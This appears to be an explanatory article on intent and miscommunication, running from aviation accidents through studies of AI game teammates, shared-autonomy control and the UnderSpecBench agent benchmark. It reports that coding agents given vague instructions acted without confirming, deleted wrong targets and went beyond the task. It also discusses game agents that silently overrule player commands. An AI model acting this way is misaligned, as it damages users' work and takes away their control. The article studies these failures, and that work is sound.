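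The KLM flight engineer heard a later exchange between the tower and Pan Am and asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was. Seconds later the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people. The engineer had asked the right question, but the captain couldn't see the Pan Am aircraft either, so only a call to the tower could have settled it.

The controller could have exposed the misunderstanding by asking "Are you holding position?", or the KLM crew could have asked "Are we cleared for take-off?" Either question called for a yes or no about the action itself. The Spanish report nevertheless mainly blames the captain for taking off without clearance, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on misunderstanding by both sides. The Spanish investigators recommended keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. Under today's rules, controllers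 and pilots say "take-off" only to give, repeat or cancel permission for it, and otherwise say "departure". A crew that hears only "departure" therefore knows it doesn't yet have permission.

### Avianca 52, 1990

At Tenerife, one short phrase could be understood in two ways. The crew of Avianca flight 52 described their problem several times, but none of the controllers understood how serious it was.

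The flight from Colombia to New York reached the area in bad weather on 25 January 1990, and controllers made it circle for a total of an hour and 17 minutes. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the first officer eventually told a controller that they needed "priority" and could wait only about five more minutes. When asked about their alternate airport, the first officer said it had been Boston, but they were running out of fuel and could no longer reach it. The controllers told the next team about the five-minute limit but not that the aircraft could no longer reach Boston.

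The first attempt to land failed. The captain told the first officer to say they were in an emergency, but the first officer told the tower they would try again and were "running out of fuel". When the captain asked whether the message had gone out, the first officer said yes. A controller then proposed a circuit of about 15 miles before the next approach and asked whether that was fine with them and their fuel. "I guess so, thank you very much," the first officer replied. The engines stopped before the aircraft could reach the runway, and 73 of the 158 people on board died.

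The captain meant that they had to land at once. The controllers understood that the aircraft was short of fuel, like many others after long delays that night, but could manage another circuit. By convention, controllers must put an aircraft first when its crew declares an "emergency". The words "priority" and "running out of fuel" did not require this, though the investigators thought the crew may have believed they did.

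The captain checked that the first officer had sent a message, but not which words it contained. Asking "Did you say emergency?" would have revealed that the first officer had not. The controller did ask about fuel, but in a way that made it easy to answer with a polite yes. "How many minutes of fuel do you have left?" would have been much harder to answer vaguely. The safety board first cited the crew's failure to manage their fuel and declare an emergency, then listed the lack of standard, easily understood terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Under international rules introduced in 2012, pilots use the fixed phrases "minimum fuel" when any further delay could become a problem and "mayday fuel" in an emergency.

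### What read-back catches

Investigators wrote both reports knowing how the flights had ended. "We are now at take-off" looks ominous to anyone who knows about the collision, but the controller heard it as one routine message among many. Accident reports also cover only flights that went wrong. Crews may have used equally vague phrases on thousands of other flights without harm, and nobody transcribed those. The two cases show how a misreading can persist despite several chances to correct it, but not how often that happens.

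Recordings of ordinary radio traffic provide a better estimate of how often pilots repeat messages incorrectly. Controllers and pilots rely on read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender confirms or corrects it. If a controller assigns 9,000 feet and the pilot repeats "5,000", the controller can correct the mistake before the aircraft changes altitude. In the 1990s, the human-factors researcher Kim Cardosi and colleagues analysed tapes from US control centres and towers for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots read back fewer than 1% of messages incorrectly, and controllers corrected most of these errors.

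A bare "roger" gives much less protection, because it shows only that a message arrived. Sperry counted such replies as acknowledgements, and the best naval crews gave more of them. But an officer can say "aye aye" to an order they have misheard.

Read-back works well for an altitude because the words contain nearly everything the pilot needs, and a pilot who has misheard the number will repeat the wrong one. But a pilot who has misunderstood the purpose of a message can still repeat it perfectly. The KLM crew and the controller understood differently whether the aircraft could take off. The first officer left out some details of the route when he read it back, but even a flawless read-back of the route would not have revealed that misunderstanding.

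Suppose that pilots mishear 1% of messages and misread the purpose of another 1%, and that read-back exposes two-thirds of the mishearings. By Bayes' rule, after a read-back that reveals no error, the chance that the pilot misheard falls to about 0.3%, but the chance that they misread the purpose stays at about 1%, because a pilot who misread it would have repeated the same words as one who understood. The sender may even feel safer after hearing their words repeated correctly. An AI crew member that repeated every order verbatim would create the same false reassurance.

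To catch a misread purpose, the sender has to ask a question whose answer depends on how the receiver understood that purpose. Before the battle, a battalion commander could have asked a subordinate, "What will you do if the road is blocked?" and learned that the subordinate would stay put when the plan required a detour. Such questions take longer than a read-back, and the sender has to think of the situation in advance, although at Tenerife the controller only needed to ask what the aircraft was doing.

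## Experiments with AI teammates that receive commands

Researchers can inspect the rule an AI system uses to turn a signal into an action, which they can't do with a company commander or an airline pilot. They can also change the rule and have the same people play again. Gao and colleagues did this in 2023 in the game Honor of Kings, comparing AI teammates that ignored a player's commands, picked one at random or selected the most valuable one.

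### From a ping to an action

When a player in Honor of Kings drags a signal button onto a spot on the minimap, teammates see a yellow circle there. The system converts this signal into a command that specifies one of the map's 144 cells, an event (what to do there) and the standard 20-second limit. Each AI player also generates its own command, then chooses one of the available commands and follows it for 20 seconds before choosing again.

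Gao and colleagues trained three neural networks. One of them, the proposal network, generates the AI player's own commands. It learned from replays of the top 1% of players by predicting where each character would be and what it would be doing 20 seconds later.

An action network carries out the chosen command. In training it earned the game's usual rewards, such as those for kills and destroyed towers, plus a bonus for each step towards the commanded location. With a very large bonus, the agent completed nearly every command but won far fewer matches, because following poor commands could get it killed. Gao and colleagues chose a bonus at which the agent completed 82% of commands, close to the human rate of 80%, and still won about half its matches against the strongest existing agents.

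A selector estimates what each command is worth. For the next 20 seconds, it counts:

Value of a command = rewards before arriving + 2 × rewards after arriving

It then adds the value of later commands at a discount. Rewards after arriving count double because a trip to the dragon is pointless if the team can't kill it in time. In an invented example, an agent near the pit expects to earn 0.2 on the way and 1.5 once there, so the command is worth 0.2 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.2. An agent at the far end of the map also expects 0.2 on the way but would arrive too late to earn anything at the pit, so the command is worth only 0.2. If clearing nearby enemy troops is worth 1 to each agent, the nearer one goes to the dragon and the other stays to clear troops.

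The agent keeps the location in the player's command but discards the event, because Gao and colleagues considered it impractical to design a separate reward for every possible event. When it arrives, it does whatever its own network rates most highly there. The player therefore controls only one of the four parts of intent, the object, and can specify it only as a place. The agent chooses the action and the limits, and the clock determines the extent. This does little harm if the player wants the dragon dead, because attacking is usually the best thing to do at its pit. But an agent sent to watch the pit may start the fight alone, and a warning to stay away doesn't fit a command that begins with a place to go.

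### Ignoring, following and selecting

Fifteen players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% tried all three kinds of teammate without knowing which they had. They always played against five agents that followed only their own commands. Gao and colleagues slowed the agents' reactions to match those of strong human players. The table shows the percentage of matches each team won.

| Team | Agents ignored commands | Agents picked at random | Agents selected |
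|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Agents that selected won most often with every team, and agents that picked at random did worse than those that ignored the player. Results were similar in matches without people, where teams that selected won 57.8% of the time against the strongest existing agents, compared with 49.2% for teams that kept to their own plans and 39.5% for teams that always took the nearest command.

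If each top-1% player divided 20 matches equally among the three kinds of teammate, each figure in the second row comes from about 100 matches. A gap as large as that between 42% and 54% would then arise by chance about 9% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the whole table, since the three kinds of teammate rank in the same order in all four rows.

Some of the extra wins may have come from players following the selecting agents' good advice, rather than from the agents following players' commands. The selecting agents also sent commands to the players, who followed 73% to 79% of them, while the agents that ignored commands sent none. Similarly, players rated the random agents' advice below 2 out of 5, so bad advice may have contributed to those agents' poor results. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the random agents did what the player asked, so the experiment can't show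 how well a fully obedient agent would have done.

Players rated the selecting agents 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 overall. They thought the random agents responded to commands slightly better than the agents that ignored commands, but rated the random agents much lower overall (about 1.3 against 2.6), apparently because players kept losing with them.

### Inferring intent or overruling it

The selecting agents followed 73.05% of the commands from top-1% players, about the same rate at which those players followed each other's commands (74.91%). The agents followed only 61.17% of the commands from top-30% players, who followed each other's commands 72.34% of the time.

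Gao and colleagues conclude that the selector's values are close to those of strong players. They also describe a scene with three competing commands in which the selector's choices matched strong players' rankings. But similar compliance rates don't show that two receivers accept the same commands. If each rejected a different 27% of commands, they would disagree on 54%.

The selector estimates how much a command will help, not what the player meant. The two match only if the player wants what the agent's rewards measure. That was likely in the experiment, because Gao and colleagues told participants to win as often as possible and paid them $5 a match plus $2 for a win. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), a later Honor of Kings study, surveyed players and found that they also wanted a high personal score, memorable moments and more of the game's resources.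 An agent that leaves such a player to clear troops elsewhere may improve the team's chance of winning without helping the player with these other goals.

Selecting is therefore closer to judging a proposal than to inferring an intent. This can be the better policy when the agent knows as much as the player and plays better. Both conditions held here, since teammates share what they can see and the agents were stronger than even the top-1% players. The policy is riskier if the player knows something that the agent doesn't. The player may also be unable to tell a refusal from a misunderstanding, because commands are the only messages in the system and an agent can't say that it has declined one. To measure inference, researchers would have to ask players what they meant by each ping and compare the answers with what the agent assumed.

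### Requests that only break ties

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) describes an agent that plays the board game Gnomes at Night with a human. The two players take turns moving one piece through a maze. Each sees different walls, and only one can see the treasure. A language model, GPT-3.5, sorts each typed message from the human into one of nine labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". A search program then simulates 100 continuations and picks a move. The agent uses the human's request only to choose between moves that the search rates equally. Messages about walls have more influence. If the human reports that a wall blocks a move the agent suggested, the agent drops that move from its plans.

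Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people, who each played with another person, this agent, or a mute version of it. Pairs with the communicating agent reached the treasure in fewer turns than pairs with the mute one in four of five rounds, but were less efficient than human pairs. In the fifth round, a long wall blocked every direct route to the treasure, and human pairs did much better than pairs with either agent. Chen and colleagues suspect that this round required planning further ahead, while their labels could express only one move at a time.

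Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on 286 snippets of conversation between human partners, using a tenth of them as examples. The model identified the speaker's intent 74.32% of the time but predicted the next move only 53.31% of the time. They take this as support for inferring the intent first and leaving the choice of move to the search program. That is sensible, but predicting the move is the harder task, because a partner who understands "go right" may still go down because of a wall that neither the speaker nor the model can see. For the same reason, how often an agent complies is a poor measure of how well it understands.

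People were less satisfied with the communicating agent than with the mute one (2.83 against 3.22 out of 5), though the difference was not statistically significant. Human partners scored 4.45. The mute agent's rating may be too high because many of its partners gave up. Its games fell from 48 in the first round to 28 in the last, while the communicating agent's fell from 45 to 39. People rated their partner after playing, so those who rated the mute agent were probably its more patient partners.

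The communicating agent may also have sent too many messages. It sent nearly 18 a round, about twice as many as its human partner. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, trained agents to limit how many messages they sent. In a traffic game where one person worked with several agents, the right message rate reduced the person's mental load and improved the team's results.

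### A pilot that waits to be asked

An AI teammate can also say too little. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) put an AI pilot in a crew of three that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets and communicated only by text chat. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the speed and altitude limits, the pilot and photographer agreed on settings, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. The pilot was a program of about 2,400 rules built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. It had trouble with free text, so its teammates had to write to it using a template.

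The journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares crews with three kinds of pilot. Ten crews had the AI as pilot, ten had a novice, and ten had an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

| Average | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
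| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The team scores of the AI and novice crews did not differ significantly. The AI pilot stopped responding in four missions, and Cooke and colleagues replaced the scores for those missions with statistical estimates. A crew that depended on this pilot would therefore have done worse than the table shows.

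The AI pilot rarely volunteered information. In a ten-minute chat sample from *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a conference presentation by Cooke (2019), the pilot sent three messages, all questions. Cooke and colleagues describe these crews as pulling information more than pushing it, but the evidence for this is the missing updates and repeated requests rather than a larger number of questions. Novice crews' inquiries about each other's status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 over five missions as they learned to work together, while the AI crews' inquiries stayed between 5 and 6. With so few inquiries, the AI crews could even have a good anticipation ratio.

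The pilot's habits seem to have affected the whole crew. Team scores fell between the first and last missions with the AI pilot, rose with the experimenter and did not change significantly with the novices. Cooke calls this entrainment, meaning that teammates fall into one member's pattern of communication. The experimenter's crews are the more hopeful example, because one person made the whole crew more efficient by passing on information at the right time. However, the experimenter also flew better, so communication can't fully explain the crews' improvement.

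The message template may explain some of the rigidity. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* reports that navigators in this experiment copied the examples in their instructions, and suggests that this may have held back even the crews with human pilots. Being told that a teammate is a machine seems to matter less. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 crews that their human pilot was a computer, and both groups scored almost the same (256 and 259). When asked afterwards, 90% of the people told this said they had suspected the pilot was human, but the question may have prompted that answer.

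Cooke also describes a follow-up in which an experimenter imitated the AI pilot and failed on purpose. Crews recovered from 65% of display failures and 64% of failures in which the pilot misunderstood them. With practice, they got better at handling display failures but worse at handling misunderstandings, and their trust in the pilot fell. A faulty display is usually easy to see, but a crew may have to infer a misunderstanding from the pilot's behaviour.

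### Speaking to language models

Language models have made such templates unnecessary, but researchers have only begun to test these models as partners in fast games. *LeagueBot* (2026), which studies a voice companion that advises League of Legends beginners, finds little earlier research on talking to language models in competitive games.

*F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI squadmate that takes spoken orders in the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. A small, fast language model splits an order such as "take cover behind that tree" into an action and a target, and gives a confidence score. If confidence is low, a larger model interprets the order instead and writes a short program of basic actions. Another part of the system finds the target by comparing the player's description with the names and pictures of nearby objects, then weighing their distance and direction.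 It can therefore choose a closer tree over one that fits the description perfectly.

The system chose the correct action for 87.2% of 2,550 commands and took about 0.6 seconds to respond. The commands came from 100 sessions, so the system made about three mistakes per session. When the small model has low confidence, the system uses a larger model rather than asking the player. This is quick and often sufficient, but a larger model still lacks information that only the player has, such as which of two similar doors they meant.

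The test also can't separate understanding from lucky guesses, because players marked each action as a success or failure and annotators reviewed only the failures. Wei and colleagues then asked 24 regular players who had used the system before to compare it with other ways of playing. The players preferred it to a wheel of fixed commands, but the study recorded their opinions about winning, not their win rates.

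*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured wins in the strategy game StarCraft II. A player speaks to a language model, which proposes a change of strategy. If the player approves, the model adjusts a program that carries out the strategy. Twelve people each played three matches with this assistant and three without it against the game's built-in opponent. The four novices won none of their 12 matches alone and five of 12 (42%) with the assistant. Intermediate players improved from 58% to 75%, and experts won every match either way. The program also handles much of the routine play, so novices may have won because it played well for them, not because the model interpreted their commands correctly. The language models dated from 2024, and newer ones may interpret commands better.

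The researchers rated how well the assistant followed instructions at 4.1 out of 5 for novices and 4.4 for intermediate players, but only 2.8 for experts, who rated its helpfulness 3.1. In Honor of Kings, by contrast, the agents followed stronger players more often. The form of the signal may explain the difference. An expert's ping looks the same as anyone else's, so the agent only has to judge whether it is a good idea, whereas a spoken order can be as detailed as the expert likes and may require something the program can't do. Misreadings are also easier to notice when the player is an expert. If a player asks for the best way to beat armoured units, almost any sensible strategy will seem to follow the request, but a player who orders a particular attack can see at once that the assistant has done something else.

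## Experiments with AI partners that read actions or noisy controls

An AI teammate can also help someone who gives no commands, by working out their goal from their actions. *CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) tested this in a maze game in which a shepherd, played by a person, and a dog, played by the AI, hunt three ghosts. Only the shepherd can shoot. The ghosts run from anyone who comes within four steps, so the dog has to cut off their escape, which works only if it chases the same ghost as the shepherd.

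### Which ghost the shepherd wants

The program that controls the dog treats each ghost as a separate small problem and solves all three before play begins. During the game, it tracks the probability that the shepherd is chasing each ghost. It updates each probability by inverse planning, based on how sensible the shepherd's last step would be for someone chasing that ghost. The update also assumes an 80% chance that the shepherd sticks with the current ghost at each step and a 20% chance of switching. The dog then takes the action with the highest value averaged over the three ghosts.

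Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with the AI dog and once with a dog controlled by one of the researchers, without knowing which was which. They finished the first three levels about equally fast with either dog. On the fifth level, the largest, they took 4.3% longer with the AI.

The fourth level caused the most trouble. One path through its maze could have led the shepherd to any of the ghosts, so a player who took it revealed almost nothing about which ghost they were after. The AI dog needed several turns to find the right ghost, while the human expert closed in sooner. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the delay to the program's initial assumption that every ghost was equally likely to be the target. The expert may have had a better idea of which ghost a player would try first. Players who took a different route through the same level got good help.

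### How a wrong first guess persists

Early steps towards the wrong goal do more damage than ambiguous ones. In an invented example, the shepherd wants ghost C but misreads the maze and takes four steps towards ghost A. Each step is twice as likely for someone chasing A as for someone chasing B or C. The shepherd then turns round, and each new step is twice as likely for someone chasing C. The table compares a program that uses the 80% rule with one that assumes the goal never changes.

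| Steps so far | A, goal may change | C, goal may change | A, goal fixed | C, goal fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four towards A | 74% | 13% | 89% | 6% |
| Then one towards C | 52% | 32% | 84% | 11% |
| Then two towards C | 35% | 49% | 76% | 19% |

The first program favours C after two steps, but the second needs five. Allowing for a change of mind therefore also helps when the player never changed their mind and the program's guess was wrong.

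After a wrong guess, the dog corrects its probabilities faster than its position. By the time C becomes the most probable target, the dog may be at the far end of the maze and have to walk back. A wrong guess can also look correct, because the shepherd may give up on C and shoot ghost A once the dog has cornered it. Nguyen and colleagues recorded players' ratings and finishing times but not which ghost they had wanted first, so we can't tell how often this happened.

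### Waiting for evidence, or acting and being corrected

How soon an observer can recognise a goal depends on the task. In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built an AI coach that watches two teammates and interrupts when they seem to be following different plans. In one task, a person and a robot must work together to lift each of three heavy boxes and carry it to a truck. They can't talk, and each sees only part of the room. A teammate carrying a box is almost certainly going to the truck, but one with empty hands could be heading for any of the boxes. The coach therefore has the least evidence while the teammates are choosing a box, which is when they most need to agree.

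Seo and colleagues trained the coach on games in which 40 people marked where they were going as they played. The coach estimates each teammate's current goal and calculates how much better the pair would do with a shared plan. It interrupts only if that gain exceeds the loss from the pause by a set margin.

Sixty other people then played, half of them with the coach. Scores in the box task were 150 minus the time taken, with a point subtracted for each interruption. They averaged 90.8 with the coach and 78.6 without it. In a second task, coached teams rescued 6.1 of seven flood victims on average, and uncoached teams rescued 5.3. But the coach could see the whole map and recommended the best plan, while the other group got no advice. A coach that recommended the best plan at fixed intervals, without inferring anyone's intent, might have helped almost as much.

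*AssistanceZero* describes a helper that acts before it is sure which of a vast number of possible goals a person has. The person builds a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that the AI can't see. The AI predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches ahead for useful moves. If it builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it infers the right height and removes the others. Breaking a block is good evidence that it was misplaced, because few people would remove one that belonged there.

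Sixteen people each built a house once alone and once with each of three helpers, then rated each helper's usefulness out of 5. An expert human scored 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1, and an AI trained to imitate a human helper 1.7. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. An AI trained with a standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early placements were wrong and lost points.

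A misplaced block takes one action to remove, which makes early guesses cheaper in Minecraft than in the maze.

### What a Hanabi hint carries

People do send signals in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack of each colour in ascending order and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a particular colour or number. Discarding a card restores one token. The third wrong play ends the game.

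Taken literally, the hint "red" only identifies which of the partner's cards are red. But a player with few hint tokens is unlikely to waste one, so a hint that marks a single card often means "play this now".

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players gain from this extra meaning. For each card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If eight unseen cards fit the hints equally well and three of them are playable, that chance is 5 in 8. They then compared these predictions with the actual outcomes.

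| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People with the AI "Full" | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| People with the AI "Intentional" | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| People with the AI "Outer" | 40.6% | 34.4% |

Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer chooses hints to be informative. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand (39% against about 36%), but they were less helpful for deciding what to play. When people played a card straight after a hint, it failed 31% of the time with Outer and only about 8% of the time with the other two.

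People also learn from what a partner leaves unsaid. In human pairs, cards that had received no hint failed 22% of the time, compared with a predicted 69%. With AI partners, such cards failed 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 72%. People may have read meaning into an AI's silence when there was none, though the records can't confirm this.

The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so they were probably more skilled than the people who played with AIs. Two of the 228 participants made more than half the human plays in the AI games. The advantage of Full and Intentional over Outer is better supported, because it held when Fukushima and colleagues compared how the same people did with different partners.

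### Conventions that only a copy understands

An AI can become excellent at Hanabi by playing with copies of itself and still be a poor partner for anyone else. Suppose a hint of "red" comes to mean "discard your oldest card" during training. This works when both players are copies, and the AI scores no higher for choosing a meaning that a person would guess. A second AI, trained separately, may use "blue" for the same purpose. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, and they scored barely above zero.

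Other-Play, a later training method, discourages agents from relying on arbitrary differences such as which colour is which. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists average scores of 24.1 for an Other-Play agent playing with itself, 22.5 with other AIs and 15.8 with people. The method assumes that partners have prepared for strangers in the same way, whereas people often agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards. Some Other-Play agents also still use private codes, such as a colour hint that means the partner should discard the fifth card.

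Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. They found no significant difference in score, although a moderate one could easily go undetected in a group this small. Participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt a better mutual understanding with it. Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, presumably because they expected it to follow conventions they already knew. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Three people reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent, and all three still strongly preferred SmartBot.

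*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people, found that the game score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the AI's actions were. This is a problem for developers who use the score to choose between agents. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers artificial players trained on more than 100,000 human games, so that developers don't have to recruit people for every test. Tests with these players can show whether an agent fits human conventions, but not whether people would want to play with it again.

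### Language models as Hanabi partners

Language models are trained on text that discusses Hanabi, so they may know some human conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. When four of the stronger models had to keep track of earlier hints themselves, their scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points, so part of their weakness was memory rather than misread intent. Teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored between the two models' own results, and their scores did not collapse as those of the separately trained learning agents had. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may play better.

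Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, asked models to explain their hints and to interpret the ones they received. Across 14 models, game score correlated at 0.76 with how well receivers understood the reason for a hint and at 0.58 with how well senders predicted the receiver's interpretation. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on interpretation, but with only 14 models, a difference this large between the correlations would arise by chance about one time in eight. Another language model graded the explanations, and greater general ability would tend to raise a model's scores on all three measures.

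*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light as a signal to a partner. The pair earns 10 points if the partner then names the animal correctly and loses 10 if not. The first player can instead remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, which guarantees the pair 5 points. If the partner always guesses, the light is the better choice only when the chance of a correct reading exceeds 75%. Between strangers it is about 50%, because nothing in the game links the light to either animal.

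Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched it on for a cat. In one failed game, its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that a light naturally meant a dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and almost always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. Two small models chose the wall while several larger ones took the risk of choosing the light, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the tested models choose the wall consistently. But in games that gave partners time to develop a convention, the same instruction stopped them from doing so.

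These three studies show that language models can misread each other's hints. None paired a model with a person, and people might misread those hints more or less often.

### Blending a person's control with an AI's guess

Sometimes a person tries to control every movement of a device, such as a robot arm, but the signal from their joystick or brain-computer interface is too weak or noisy to do it well. A brain-computer interface uses a decoder to turn brain activity into movement. In shared autonomy, an AI guesses the target and helps the person reach it. *Towards Effective Human-AI Teams* (Lee, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2019) cites several earlier studies in which this help was effective and users liked it.

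The simplest way to combine the two inputs is a weighted average:

Movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × AI's input

The person has full control at α = 0, and the AI has full control at α = 1. A system can raise α as the AI becomes more confident about the target. It can also choose help that suits several targets at once, as the dog did when it averaged over the ghosts.

In 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Four participants, one of them paralysed, used scalp electrodes rather than implants to move a cursor to targets on a screen and to move blocks with a robot arm. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his rate without it. He also completed the block task, which he couldn't do unaided. One person's results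 can't show how much other paralysed users would benefit. Both tasks also had only a few plausible targets, which made it easier for the copilot to guess the intended one.

### When the person wants something else

Suppose a person steering a robot hand wants a cup 45° to the right, but the AI predicts that they want one straight ahead. Each pushes at full strength towards its own target. When α, the AI's share of control, is 0.3, the hand moves 32° to the right. At α = 0.7 it moves only 13° to the right, and the person will probably push further to the right to compensate. That won't work, because once α exceeds about 0.59, no push the person can make will send the hand towards the cup they want.

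The AI may also become more confident as the person resists. For example, it might consider only two targets, one straight ahead and one to the left, and start with equal probabilities. A push to the right is unlikely for either, say 5% for the target ahead and 0.5% for the one on the left. Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the listed targets, so the probability of "straight ahead" rises to 91% after one such push and 99% after two. If α depends on this probability, pushing right to regain control leaves the person with less of it.

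Adding "something else" to the AI's list of possible goals helps it recognize when it should hand back control. Suppose "something else" starts at a probability of 10%, the two targets split the rest equally, and the AI assumes that someone with an unknown goal is equally likely to push in any of eight directions. The probability of "something else" then rises to 34% after the first push to the right and 58% after the second, and the AI can hand back control.

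The AssistanceZero experiment has a similar limit. The test houses were new to the helper but came from the same collection as its training houses, so the experiment doesn't show what the helper would do for someone who wanted to build something else, such as a bridge.

Noise makes an unexpected goal harder to recognise. A joystick push to the right is probably deliberate, but a brain decoder may produce the same movement by mistake. With a decoder, the AI therefore needs more signals in that direction to tell a deliberate movement from an error, and meanwhile the hand keeps moving towards the wrong cup. If the AI instead defers to these signals too soon, it withdraws help from the people with the weakest signals, who need it most.

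## Benchmarks of agents given incomplete instructions

A typed instruction reaches an agent intact, but it may lack a detail the agent needs. Researchers measure the effect of such omissions by removing parts of an instruction while keeping the task the same. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with software bug reports. Agents worked from shortened reports, and in some runs they could question a simulated user, a second language model that had the full text. If agents succeed more often with the full instruction over many runs, the missing text is the likely reason, because nothing else has changed.

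### One task in 32 wordings

UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, covers routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches, restarting services and silencing alerts. They based each of its 69 tasks on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. For each task they wrote one complete instruction, then derived 31 others by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The wordings vary in how clear the purpose is (four levels), how certain the target is (four levels) and how far the damage could reach (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stay the same across each task's wordings.

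Suppose a project has three branches that look old: alex/login-test, which is finished, alex/login-draft, which holds unfinished work, and sam/search-test. The user wants the first one deleted. These invented wordings follow the benchmark's definitions:

| Instruction | What changed | What the agent can work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete alex/login-test. I've merged its work." | Nothing | Everything it needs |
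| "Delete Alex's login branch." | Vaguer target | Two branches fit, and one holds unfinished work |
| "Delete the old one." | Vaguest target | All three branches fit |
| "alex/login-test is in the way of tonight's release. Sort it out." | Vaguer purpose | The branch, but not whether to delete, merge or rename it |
| "Delete alex/login-test. The whole company works from this project." | Wider damage | Everything it needs, plus a reason to double-check |

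The benchmark also combines these changes, as in "The old one is in the way of tonight's release. Sort it out."

A program scores each run by comparing the project before and after. It checks whether the agent carried out the intended action, whether it touched a wrong target, and whether it went further than the task required. A run is a safe success only if the first answer is yes and the other two are no. An agent that deletes all three branches has deleted the right one, so it would pass a test that checked only for completion, but UnderSpecBench fails it for deleting the other two.

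Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness, and also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. All five worked in sealed containers and could run any command without asking for permission.

### Guessing at the target

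The table compares the clearest and vaguest levels of each feature, averaged over the other two features. The last three columns include only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Feature | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named → vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Purpose: explicit → vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
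| Damage: contained → shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets caused by far the most harm. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and went ahead without confirming it. The two kinds of error overlap, since acting on an object that belongs to someone else can count as both.

Much of the fall in safe success is inevitable, because an agent that deletes one of three equally likely branches will be right a third of the time, however capable it is. The first column is a better measure of the agents' judgement, because the sensible response to "the old one" is to stop and ask. They acted in 59.5% of those runs, only about 11 points less often than when the instruction named the target. Multiplying the columns shows that, over all runs, wrong-target errors rose from about 7% to 45% and safe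 successes fell from 48% to 5%.

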